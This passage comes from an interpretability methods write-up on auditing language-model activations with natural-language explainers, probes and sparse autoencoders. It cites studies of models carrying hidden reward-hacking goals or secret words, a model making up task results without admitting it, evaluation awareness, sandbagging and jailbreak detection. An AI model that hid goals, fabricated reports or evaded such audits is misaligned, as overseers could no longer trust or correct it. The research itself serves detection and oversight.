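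Human grades are imperfect too. Late in the project, human graders regraded some of the descriptions that people had already graded. Where the original human grade had disagreed with the model graders' grade, the new one was closer to the model graders' in about two-thirds of cases.

### Reading the wrong layer

If the score is sound, the next thing to check is which activation the explainer read. The choice of layer mattered for the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit reward-model biases, where only the NLAs for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the reward model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reason to look there because earlier researchers had found a direction for reward-model bias at that layer. They tried nine prompts, from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe, and read the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Some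 descriptions named the invented Oxford study from which the model had learned about the biases.

An auditor without that earlier work might well have chosen a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, as the researchers did for their main evaluations. The auditor could then have correctly reported that NLAs did not find the hidden motive at that layer, but not that the model lacked it.

The comparison between layers is a little noisy. The researchers counted mentions by matching strings, and at the earlier layer the count spiked about halfway through NLA training for reasons they do not understand. Anyone comparing two layers should therefore look at more than one training checkpoint.

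Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect with a single NLA. They trained it only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, then applied it to versions of the model that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. A language model read each description and made three guesses at the word. For six of the words, including "moon", "ship" and "flag", the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing chose these six words because the words showed the effect, so early layers may not be better in general.

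The NLA could name the words when it read an early layer, so its worse results at layer 24 were not due to an inability to express them. Layer 24 may hold less information about the secret, or hold it in a form that this NLA reads poorly. The injectivity theorem doesn't help decide between these possibilities, because it concerns what is present in principle.

The researchers also built an NLA that reads layers 8 through 35 at once, though its reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. It did better than the original on the six words and about as well or better on most other tests. It was also better at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations at layer 12, which they say is unsurprising because it can read that layer. A success with this NLA shows that the information is somewhere in those 28 layers, but not necessarily in layer 24, so it can't settle whether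 an earlier failure at layer 24 happened because that layer lacked the information.

More input did not raise every score. It hardly changed the score on the test about the age of blog authors. Bazzani and Mossing consider three explanations for such cases, one of which is missing information.

It takes less work to apply an existing explainer to neighbouring layers. Hu and Greenblatt found that the NLAs for Gemma and Llama still worked to some extent a few layers away from where they were trained. If the information appears at a neighbouring layer, the researcher has found a better layer to examine. A failure there is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the explainer was not trained on that layer.

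### Reading the wrong token

The blackmail test, in which NLA descriptions showed suspicion less often than the transcripts did, shows the risk of sampling tokens at random. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a response as suspicious if any of 50 random tokens had a description that mentioned a test. Suppose a model writes about its suspicion for 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response. Each random token then has a 1% chance of falling in that passage, and the chance that all 50 miss it is

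0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If the suspicion could be read only within the passage, even a perfect explainer would miss it 61% of the time.

Sampling probably doesn't fully explain the failure, since the NLA also missed the suspicion at adjacent tokens. The researchers leave the reason to future work.

Some tokens are much better places to look than others, and the best ones often have little meaning of their own, so a researcher who reads activations only at words that seem relevant could miss the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break that followed, the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit", the word the model would use to end the next line. When a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, information about the reward was strong at the formula's closing bracket. In the models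 with a secret word, descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else.

Other information is spread across many tokens. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions persistently referred to that language, starting well before the model used it. Sampling tokens at random would be much more likely to reveal this kind of information.

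### Averaging over positions

Running an NLA on every token of a long transcript is expensive, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of several neighbouring tokens and describing the average. For a window of w tokens ending at token t, they scale each activation to length 1 and compute

h̄(t) = (1/w) · [h(t)/‖h(t)‖ + h(t−1)/‖h(t−1)‖ + … + h(t−w+1)/‖h(t−w+1)‖]

They tested this on the secret words and on fabrications. For the fabrications, they gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible to complete, and kept the cases where it made up a fact or status without admitting it. A judge then looked for phrases in the NLA descriptions, such as "mock license records", that suggested the model knew it was being untruthful.

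As the averaging window grew, the NLA recovered the secret word less often. Detection of fabrication rose at first and fell only once the window was longer than the fabricated passage. Bazzani and Mossing attribute the difference to how far each signal extends. The secret word is readable mainly in one place, so averaging dilutes it. Signs of fabrication are about equally likely throughout the passage, so they remain after averaging, while unrelated content from individual tokens cancels out.

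A simple model gives the same pattern. Suppose a passage of L tokens carries a signal of strength 1 at each token, and unrelated content adds independent noise of size 1 at every token. Averaging over a window of w tokens reduces the noise to 1/√w. If the window fits inside the passage, the signal stays at 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is √w. If the window is longer and covers the whole passage, the signal falls to L/w and the ratio is L/√w.

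| Tokens averaged | Ratio for a signal at 1 token | Ratio for a signal at 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 1 |

Real activations at neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the gains from averaging will usually be smaller. But a researcher who averages over 64 tokens and finds no secret has learned little about any single token in the window.

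Some of the loss came from the explainer. When Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA partly on averaged activations, it recovered more secret words from wide windows, which it could not have done if averaging had destroyed the information. The new NLA was also better at finding secret words in single activations, and they do not know why, so the gain with wide windows may not come entirely from training on averages.

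They also tried a learned average, which weights some earlier tokens more than others, and passed the result to the verbalizer alongside the 28 layers. This improved the scores for a book's historical period and made little difference on the other tests. Clues to a book's period are probably scattered through its text, which would explain why this test gained the most.

### Arithmetic in a single forward pass

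A language model produces each token in one pass through its layers, called a forward pass. If it has to answer a maths problem immediately, it computes the first token of the answer entirely in its activations. Hu and Greenblatt tested whether NLAs can reveal that computation.

The experiment used about 900 competition problems, roughly 600 from American middle-school contests and 300 from Hungarian high-school contests. The target models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each with a public NLA. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of the format and stated the problem five times, which raised accuracy modestly. The NLA described the activation at the last token before the answer, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its input did not include the problem or the answer.

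Gemma answered only 15% of the problems correctly, and Llama 18%. Many wrong answers may have been guesses with no reasoning to report, so the main results cover the 123 easiest problems. Gemma and Llama each got 45 of these right and 78 wrong.

| What the description did | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
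| Singled that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hinted at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembled a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions from Qwen's NLA were much worse. For all three models, a mention is weak evidence, because descriptions often list several candidate numbers.

In one of the best cases, Gemma correctly gave 2 as the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description contained the slope formula, the unsimplified value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with wrong candidates such as 1.5. In a more typical case, the problem was to find how many bottles of water 12 boys and 3 leaders need at 3 bottles each. The description included the number of people, 15, and the answer, 45, but also the false equation 15 × 4 = 15.

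Hu and Greenblatt conclude that NLAs can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal the reasoning. Steps could still be missing because the activation lacks the information or because the explainer fails to recover it. The test can't easily distinguish these causes because nobody knows which steps the models took. A correct answer shows that the model computed or recalled something, but not which steps it used, where they took place or what form they had.

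For example, when asked how many diagonals an octagon has, Gemma correctly answered 20, and the description gave the general formula n(n − 3)/2. The model may have put 8 into the formula, or it may have remembered the answer and recalled the formula without using it. Hu and Greenblatt found weak evidence that it used the formula. Gemma could evaluate the formula when asked directly, and when they ran the NLA on successive layers, the formula appeared at layer 38 and the answer at layer 39. But the intermediate values 5 and 40 did not appear in the description.

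A model may also reach an answer without steps that resemble a person's. When asked for the last digit of a power of 3, for example, Gemma sometimes seemed to narrow the possibilities to 3, 9, 7 and 1 and then guess. A perfect description of that process would not contain a worked solution, so a grader looking for one could mark it as a failure.

The choice of token seems reasonable. Hu and Greenblatt blocked the last token from using anything computed after the early layers at the tokens between the problem and the answer. This had a fairly small effect, so most of the relevant computation seems to happen at the last token. The choice of layer is more doubtful. In a tentative test, linear probes at that layer predicted Gemma's first answer token no better than a constant guess, though probes at the final layer did better. If Gemma had not computed its answer by that layer, even a perfect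 explainer could not have reported it.

There is also evidence against the NLAs themselves. Hu and Greenblatt changed the price of a can of soup in one problem and measured how well each NLA could rebuild the resulting activations. For all three models, the average activation across the variants was a better guess than the NLA's reconstruction, so the FVE within this set was below 0. An NLA can score well on ordinary text and still fail here, because versions of one problem differ much less than unrelated texts do. Gemma's NLA detected some of the differences between prices, but Qwen's apparently detected none. Hu and Greenblatt think better reconstruction might fix some failures to track details this small.

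Even the descriptions that seem to succeed may not reflect the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements, without access to any activation. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation as well from the best of ten imitations as from the real description, although a single imitation usually did worse. An NLA might therefore guess the problem and the answer and then invent plausible steps between them. This would also explain why steps appear more often before right answers, since plausible steps to a right answer are easier to invent than steps to a wrong one.

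The most promising explanation of a mistake had the same problem. Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description referred to Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, the smallest of which is 561. Hu and Greenblatt removed the mistake from the description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation. Gemma then answered 6.

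Control experiments weakened this apparently strong evidence that the description had found the cause. Across 65 candidate problems, edits of this kind corrected 11 answers, and edits taken from a different problem at random corrected 10, so disturbing the activation was often enough to correct the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 also easily guessed the Carmichael mistake without seeing the description.

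A second method can provide some of the evidence that this test lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 solve a problem using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before calling the tool. The researchers also used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE direction contributed to an output. A direction for "ends in 91" was active while the model processed the problem, and this earlier result influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. Both methods suggest that the model had the answer before the tool call, and the SAE direction shows part of how the model represented it, but neither method reveals the steps of the calculation.

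## Measure what a trained decoder recovers from the same activation

If the scoring, layer and token position seem sound and the explainer still fails, a researcher can replace the explainer with a decoder trained for the one property in question and change nothing else. This is a ceiling experiment, which tests how high the score can go when one stage of the pipeline is as good as the researcher can make it. Suppose an explainer gives the right answer in 45% of cases, and a probe trained on the same kind of activations gives it in 80%. The activations then contain information the explainer missed, and at least 35 points of the shortfall are due to the explainer.

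### The procedure

1. Save the exact vectors that the explainer read, from the same layer and token positions and with the same scaling. If an NLA described eight activations from each document, the decoder should receive those eight and no others.
2. Label the cases and divide them into training, validation and test sets. Keep everything from one document, and preferably from one author, in the same set.
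3. Record the score of the best constant guess, which a decoder can reach without looking at the activation.
4. Train a linear probe, then decoders of greater capacity, such as a network with one small hidden layer, followed by wider and deeper ones. Tune each on the validation set.
5. Pick the decoder with the best validation score and run it once on the test set.
6. Run the explainer on the same test cases and turn its reports into answers. Count the cases that only the decoder got right and the cases that only the explainer got right.

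The last count is useful because if the explainer is often right where the decoder is wrong, a better decoder is possible.

Step 5 reduces the effect of chance on the reported score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of decoder on activations, from logistic regression to boosted decision trees and small neural networks, and tried ten settings for each. The best test score among these fifty candidates would partly reflect chance, so they used the validation set to select one decoder and reported only that decoder's test score.

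A trained decoder's accuracy is a lower bound on the best accuracy achievable from the activation, because a better decoder may exist. Increasing the decoder's capacity in steps gives some idea of how much higher the accuracy could go. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared probes of different capacity on ELMo, an early language model that produces vectors for each word in a sentence. A linear probe labeled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and networks with one or two hidden layers reached 97.3%. Extra capacity helped more in finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. Accuracy rose from 89.0% with the simplest probe to 92.3% with one hidden layer and 93.9% with two, so the simplest probe alone would have understated the achievable accuracy by about five points.

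A plateau suggests, but doesn't prove, that the decoder has recovered all the information in the activation. All the decoders tried may share a weakness, or there may be too few labelled examples for the larger ones to show an advantage. Retraining on half the data is an easy way to check for the second problem. If the score drops noticeably, more data would probably raise it.

A ceiling also applies only to the kinds of cases in the test set. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines activations that combine several features at once, and withholds some combinations from training. Activations can look linear on the combinations used in training but not on the others. So a linear probe may do well on ordinary test cases and fail on new combinations, even though the activations still differ between them.

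### How many bits an accuracy proves

Accuracy can be converted into a minimum amount of information. Let Y be the property, with K equally likely classes, and let Ŷ be the decoder's answer, which is wrong a share e of the time. Write h(e) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e:

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Now imagine someone who knows Ŷ and wants to know Y.

1. Telling them whether the answer is right takes at most h(e) bits on average.
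2. If it is right, they know Y and need nothing more.
3. If it is wrong, Y is one of the other K − 1 classes, and identifying it takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. This happens a share e of the time.

The remaining uncertainty is therefore limited:

H(Y | Ŷ) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

This is Fano's inequality. The uncertainty before anyone sees the answer is log₂ K, and the decoder computes its answer from the activation A, so the data processing inequality gives

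I(Y; A) ≥ I(Y; Ŷ) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

Suppose the property is a writer's age group, with three equally common groups. Then log₂ K is 1.585 and log₂(K − 1) is 1. A decoder with 80% accuracy has e = 0.2, which proves at least

1.585 − 0.722 − 0.200 = 0.66 bits

An explainer with 45% accuracy has e = 0.55, which proves at least

1.585 − 0.993 − 0.550 = 0.04 bits

These figures assume that the researcher knows the true error rates. With 1,000 test cases, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. At 77.5%, the bottom of that range, the bound is 0.59 bits. The same adjustment lowers the explainer's bound to about 0.02 bits.

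Both figures are minimums, so subtracting 0.04 from 0.66 does not show that the explainer lost 0.62 bits. Suppose an explainer always recognises the age group but swaps the names of the two older groups. It is right a third of the time, the same as guessing, so the minimum is 0 bits. But anyone who noticed the swap could work out the age group from every answer, so the answers carry the full 1.58 bits. However low the accuracy, it does not set an upper limit on the information in the answers, let alone in the activation.

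Fano's inequality uses only whether each answer was right. If the decoder also gives probabilities, the bound that Pimentel and colleagues use, H(Y) minus the average loss, applies too and can be much higher. For example, a decoder might be certain and correct in 60% of cases and, in the other 40%, correctly narrow the age group to two equally likely options and pick one at random. Its accuracy is again 80%, but its average loss is only 0.4 bits, so this bound shows that the activation carries at least 1.18 bits about the age group, compared with 0.66 from Fano's inequality. If the decoder is overconfident, the bound from the loss can instead be lower than Fano's. A decoder that gives 99.9% probability to each answer it picks and is right 80% of the time has an average loss of about 2.2 bits. This is more than H(Y), so the bound from the loss proves nothing, while Fano's is still 0.66 bits.

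### When the probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from its own memorisation. They kept the sentences and ELMo's vectors but replaced the real part-of-speech tags. They assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

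The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the second can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words. Cutting the second probe's hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

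The flexible probe also often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural name in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", an error the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the flexible probe detected the final -s and that the word was part of a name, then combined the two itself.

A ceiling result still holds when the probe has low selectivity. Even a probe that has memorised a tag for every word has to read the word from the activation, so its success on new sentences shows that the activation contains enough information to work out the answer. This doesn't show that the target model has worked out the answer, or that an explainer could reasonably have been expected to report it. The probe learned the link between words and answers from about 40,000 labelled sentences, and the explainer may have had no such labels.

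On the grammatical dependency task, the probe with one hidden layer was more accurate on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Part of the five-point rise with capacity may therefore come from the larger probes learning the task themselves. When Hewitt and Liang chose settings with selectivity in mind, the gap between the simplest probe (91.0%) and the best network (92.8%) shrank to 1.8 points. They take the remaining gap as a sign that the simplest probe can't access some information about sentence structure.

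Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Individual words are probably easier to recognise in the first layer, which would help a probe that relies on word identity. A researcher who used accuracy alone to find the layer that best represents parts of speech might choose the wrong one.

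This dependence on the layer also makes selectivity harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. Its accuracy on random tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that, with random labels, the score on the control task depends only on the probe. This assumption is too strong because the vectors contain each word's identity, even though they can't contain the random tags, and the control task becomes easier when that identity is easier to read.

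### The cost of learning the answer

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They treat probing as communication between a sender, who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver, who has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to know every label, including the bits needed to convey the probe.

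One of their two methods, the online code, needs only an ordinary probe:

1. The sender transmits the first small block of labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender transmits the next block. Each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to it.
4. They retrain the probe on the larger set and repeat until the receiver has all the labels.

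With the blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels from t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | their activations)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. If the pattern is easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the later labels cost very little. If the probe has to memorise, it remains expensive for much longer. The other method, the variational code, adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels, so a complicated probe costs more than a simple one.

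Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The description lengths here come from the variational code and are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
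| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. This is enough to determine a word's random tag, which is the same in every sentence, but not always its real tag, since "run" can be a noun or a verb. The probe was therefore more accurate on the random tags. The description length was still shorter for the real tags, because memorising a random tag for every word takes a longer description. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

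The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

The two codes usually agreed, but not always. Voita and Titov compared trained ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. On layer 2, for the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter with the random version (54.3 thousand bits against 56.8 thousand), while the online code was shorter with the trained version. Small differences in description length should therefore be interpreted as cautiously as small differences in accuracy.

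When an explanation fails, description length helps distinguish decoder accuracy that is easy to reach from accuracy that takes a lot of data. If a decoder reaches 80% after a few dozen examples, the activation probably holds the property in a simple form, and a good explainer should be able to find it. If the decoder needs 50,000 examples, the activation still supports 80% accuracy, but an explainer that missed the property is less obviously defective. Description length also gives another lower bound on the mutual information: the entropy of the labels minus the description length per label. This bound is more cautious than the one from the finished probe's loss because it includes the bits needed to learn the decoder.

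### Splits that expose correlated cues

A probe can be accurate because it detects something that merely accompanies the property. One dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues collected contains texts written by people and by ChatGPT. An SAE direction that was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers were reading the last token, which was more often a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and more often a space in the human ones. Their logistic regression probe was also most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

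If an explanation of those activations does not mention a machine author, the probe's high score is not evidence that the explanation missed that information. The score shows only that the activations contain information about the punctuation mark. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets would not reveal the probe's reliance on this mark, because the mark predicts the label equally well in both sets.

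The split should therefore break the link between the cue and the property. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Their harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, and they found formatting differences, such as whether a request ended in brackets, that probes could use. They removed these differences and then made the test harder:

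- Some harmful requests contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's refusal. Four types appeared in training and two others only in the test set.
- Some requests contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. In the test set the innocent tasks were different ones, such as repeating the text in capitals.

A probe that had merely learned to recognise the training jailbreaks or alarming words would do badly on this test.

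*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes removing repeated texts, including any test text that also appears in training. Its probes use a small set of SAE directions, selected afresh in each training fold so that validation examples can't influence the choice. The experiments also include a probe that uses 20 randomly chosen active SAE directions, which gives some idea of what a probe can do without careful selection.

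When a researcher can't break the link by changing the texts, a control task can measure how much the cue contributes. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) use an activation from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching that activation will succeed. Patching works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. A probe that uses only the position will do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using something besides the position.

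### SAEs against probes on the raw activation

An SAE computes its coefficients from the activation alone, so comparing a probe on the coefficients with a probe on the raw activation is a ceiling experiment for the SAE. This comparison is fairer than one between a probe and an explainer that was never trained on the property, because both probes are trained with labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest such comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence logically implies another. They read the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and trained on up to 1,024 examples per task. For the SAE probes, they chose the 16 or 128 directions whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They then tested whether having SAE probes available in addition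 to the five ordinary kinds of decoder improved results.

An SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but making SAE probes available slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half the training labels flipped at random.

They also did worse when the test texts changed. A single SAE direction detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase. An auditor using this SAE on a French conversation could easily conclude that the model had not represented the living room.

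The comparison is sensitive to what the baseline gets to read. Earlier researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that took the maximum of each coefficient over every token in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this approach on 60 of their datasets:

| SAE probe reads | Ordinary probe reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
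| All tokens or last token | All tokens or last token | 8.7% |

The ordinary probe for all tokens learned one direction to weight each token and another to read the property. More than half of the SAE's apparent gain disappeared once the baseline had access to the same tokens as the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats this as direct evidence that the choice of baseline matters. It warns against attributing every disagreement between studies to pooling, because the studies also use different classifiers and select SAE directions differently.

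In one case, the SAE did better than the supposed ceiling, a decoder trained on the raw activations. CoLA is a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained decoders on the original labels and tested them on sentences where the vote contradicted the label. A single SAE direction that responds to ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 directions, which did considerably better than logistic regression on the raw activations. A flexible decoder can learn the errors in its training labels, which probably happened here. Its score then reflects how well it imitates the labels, and someone using that score as a ceiling could fault an explainer for correct answers.

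Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a larger gap on the single task they tested. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from new datasets with new jailbreaks. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect even on the new datasets. A single SAE direction could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 SAE directions fit it and did well on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on the new datasets. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

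They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. These probes were significantly worse on the new requests than probes on the original activations. The reconstruction contains the contributions of every active direction, so the restriction to a few directions can't explain this result. The result suggests that the SAE discarded information about harmful intent, or at least made it harder for a linear probe to use.

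In a discussion of the post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to part of its conclusion. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand might not give sparse probes an advantage over ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is a hypothesis about classifiers rather than SAEs. This is a good reason not to treat the sparse probes' failure as proof that the SAE found the wrong concepts. His objection applies less to the reconstruction result, which didn't depend on sparse probes.

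Another reader suggested that the SAE might have learned a concept that the model really uses but that differs slightly from the datasets' definition of "harmful intent". A probe trained on the datasets' labels would learn that definition and so have an advantage when tested against it. Smith and colleagues also leave open whether the model represents harmful intent as a single concept. The probe may be combining many concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn a single concept that is there. In either case, the activations contained enough information to detect harmful requests.

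Newer SAEs have not changed this picture much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tests a new design on the same 113 datasets and reports only a marginal improvement over earlier SAEs, although the design did clearly better on SAEBench, another set of tests. In a similar result outside language, from *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted how far off an estimate of a particle's direction would be, with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE direction passed the paper's validation tests for this property. This shows that the property is decodable but not that the SAE had lost it, because the probe could combine the whole activation and the property may have been spread over several SAE directions.

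High SAE scores also need a control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs still score well on probing tests when some of their core components are frozen at random values during training. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will match almost any property by chance. Using labels to pick the best direction is a form of training, so a direction found this way can show that the property is decodable but not that the SAE learned it as a concept.

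### Why reading the text is a different test

Giving a language model the original text is an unreliable way to measure the ceiling. The text holds at least as much information about itself as the activation does, but the model's score measures what that model can say about the text, which may be more or less than what the activation contains.

It was less in the test by Bazzani and Mossing in which Qwen3-8B did better with NLA descriptions than with the documents for almost every phrasing of the question. Their collection had 901 blog posts by writers in three age groups, 996 book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by writers with nine different native languages. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. They chose these attributes because each should help a model predict the next word, though training the model as an assistant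 probably doesn't teach it to report them.

The descriptions beat Qwen3-8B's reading of the text, so that reading was not a ceiling. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because Qwen3-8B's answer is only one way of decoding the text, and evidently not a very good one. A researcher who had taken Qwen3-8B's score as the limit would have concluded that the NLA could not be improved.

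The descriptions had some advantages over the plain text. For each blog post, Qwen3-8B received eight descriptions of each of eight activations, so it could combine 64 attempts. The NLA's warm start also used examples from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, so the NLA may have learned some skill at inferring such attributes. The comparison therefore doesn't measure exactly how much information about these attributes Qwen3-8B's activations contain.

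A stronger reader can instead lead us to overestimate what the activation contains. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with either source. Opus 4.8 can draw on knowledge that Qwen3-8B lacks, and it sees the whole document, whereas an activation taken a third of the way through can reflect only the first third. If an NLA for Qwen3-8B falls short of Opus 4.8, the missing information may never have been in the activations.

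Bazzani and Mossing use Opus 4.8's scores as a hint about what the activations contain. Neither more input nor longer training had helped the NLA much with bloggers' ages, and Opus 4.8 was also much less accurate at inferring age from the text than at inferring a book's period or a writer's native language. They suggest that Qwen3-8B's activations may hold little information about age. This is plausible because an attribute that is hard to infer from the text is also hard for the target model to compute. A more direct test would be to train a decoder on the same eight activations from each post, with no blogger in both the training and test sets. If the decoder did much better than the NLA, their explanation would be wrong. A result no better than the NLA's would give the explanation some support, depending on how many decoders they had tried and how many labelled posts they had used.

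## Check that a recovered answer came from the activation

For a correct answer to show that the activation held the information, the explainer must have got the answer from the activation. A language model used as an explainer may instead have learned the answer in training or get it from the question. It may also reconstruct the text near the activation and reason from that, which researchers call text inversion. Similarly, a probe may answer correctly because it learned the task from its labels.

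Text inversion still depends on the activation, because the explainer can only reconstruct text that the activation encodes. An answer obtained this way shows that the activation contains the relevant text, but it doesn't show that the target model had computed the answer.

An explainer often reads only a topic from the activation and supplies the rest from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. (This is not the group that trained models to describe SAE directions.) In one example, an explainer received activations from a text about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. It correctly answered the New Zealand dollar when asked for the monetary unit, but when asked for the official currency, it answered the fifty-cent coin, a phrase from the text. To produce the correct answer, it may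 have read only "New Zealand" from the activations and recalled the currency from its training.

To show that an explainer reports a fact the target model had represented, a researcher has to change what the target model represents while keeping the text and the question the same. If the explainer's answer changes to match, the explainer is reporting what the target model represents. If the answer stays the same, the explainer was probably inferring it from the topic.

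### Cues in the question

Li and colleagues also inserted wrong suggestions into their questions. In one question about the New Zealand coin, they stated that the currency must be the shekel, and the explainer's answer agreed. In another, they suggested the forint more tentatively, and the explainer's answer corrected the mistake. On average, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy more than harmless rewordings did. A correct suggestion could likewise raise the score, which may have happened in the Safety Sandbagging test.

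The order of the options can be a cue too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an activation oracle whether the target model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, once with each option first. Let d be the oracle's score for "evaluation" minus its score for "deployment". Suppose the activation contributes s to this difference, the oracle's general preference for one of the words contributes c, and being named last contributes b. Then

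d₁ = s + c − b, with "evaluation" named first

d₂ = s + c + b, with "evaluation" named last

(d₁ + d₂) / 2 = s + c

Averaging removes the effect of order but not the general preference c. A researcher can remove c by comparing the averages for two different activations, since c should be about the same for both.

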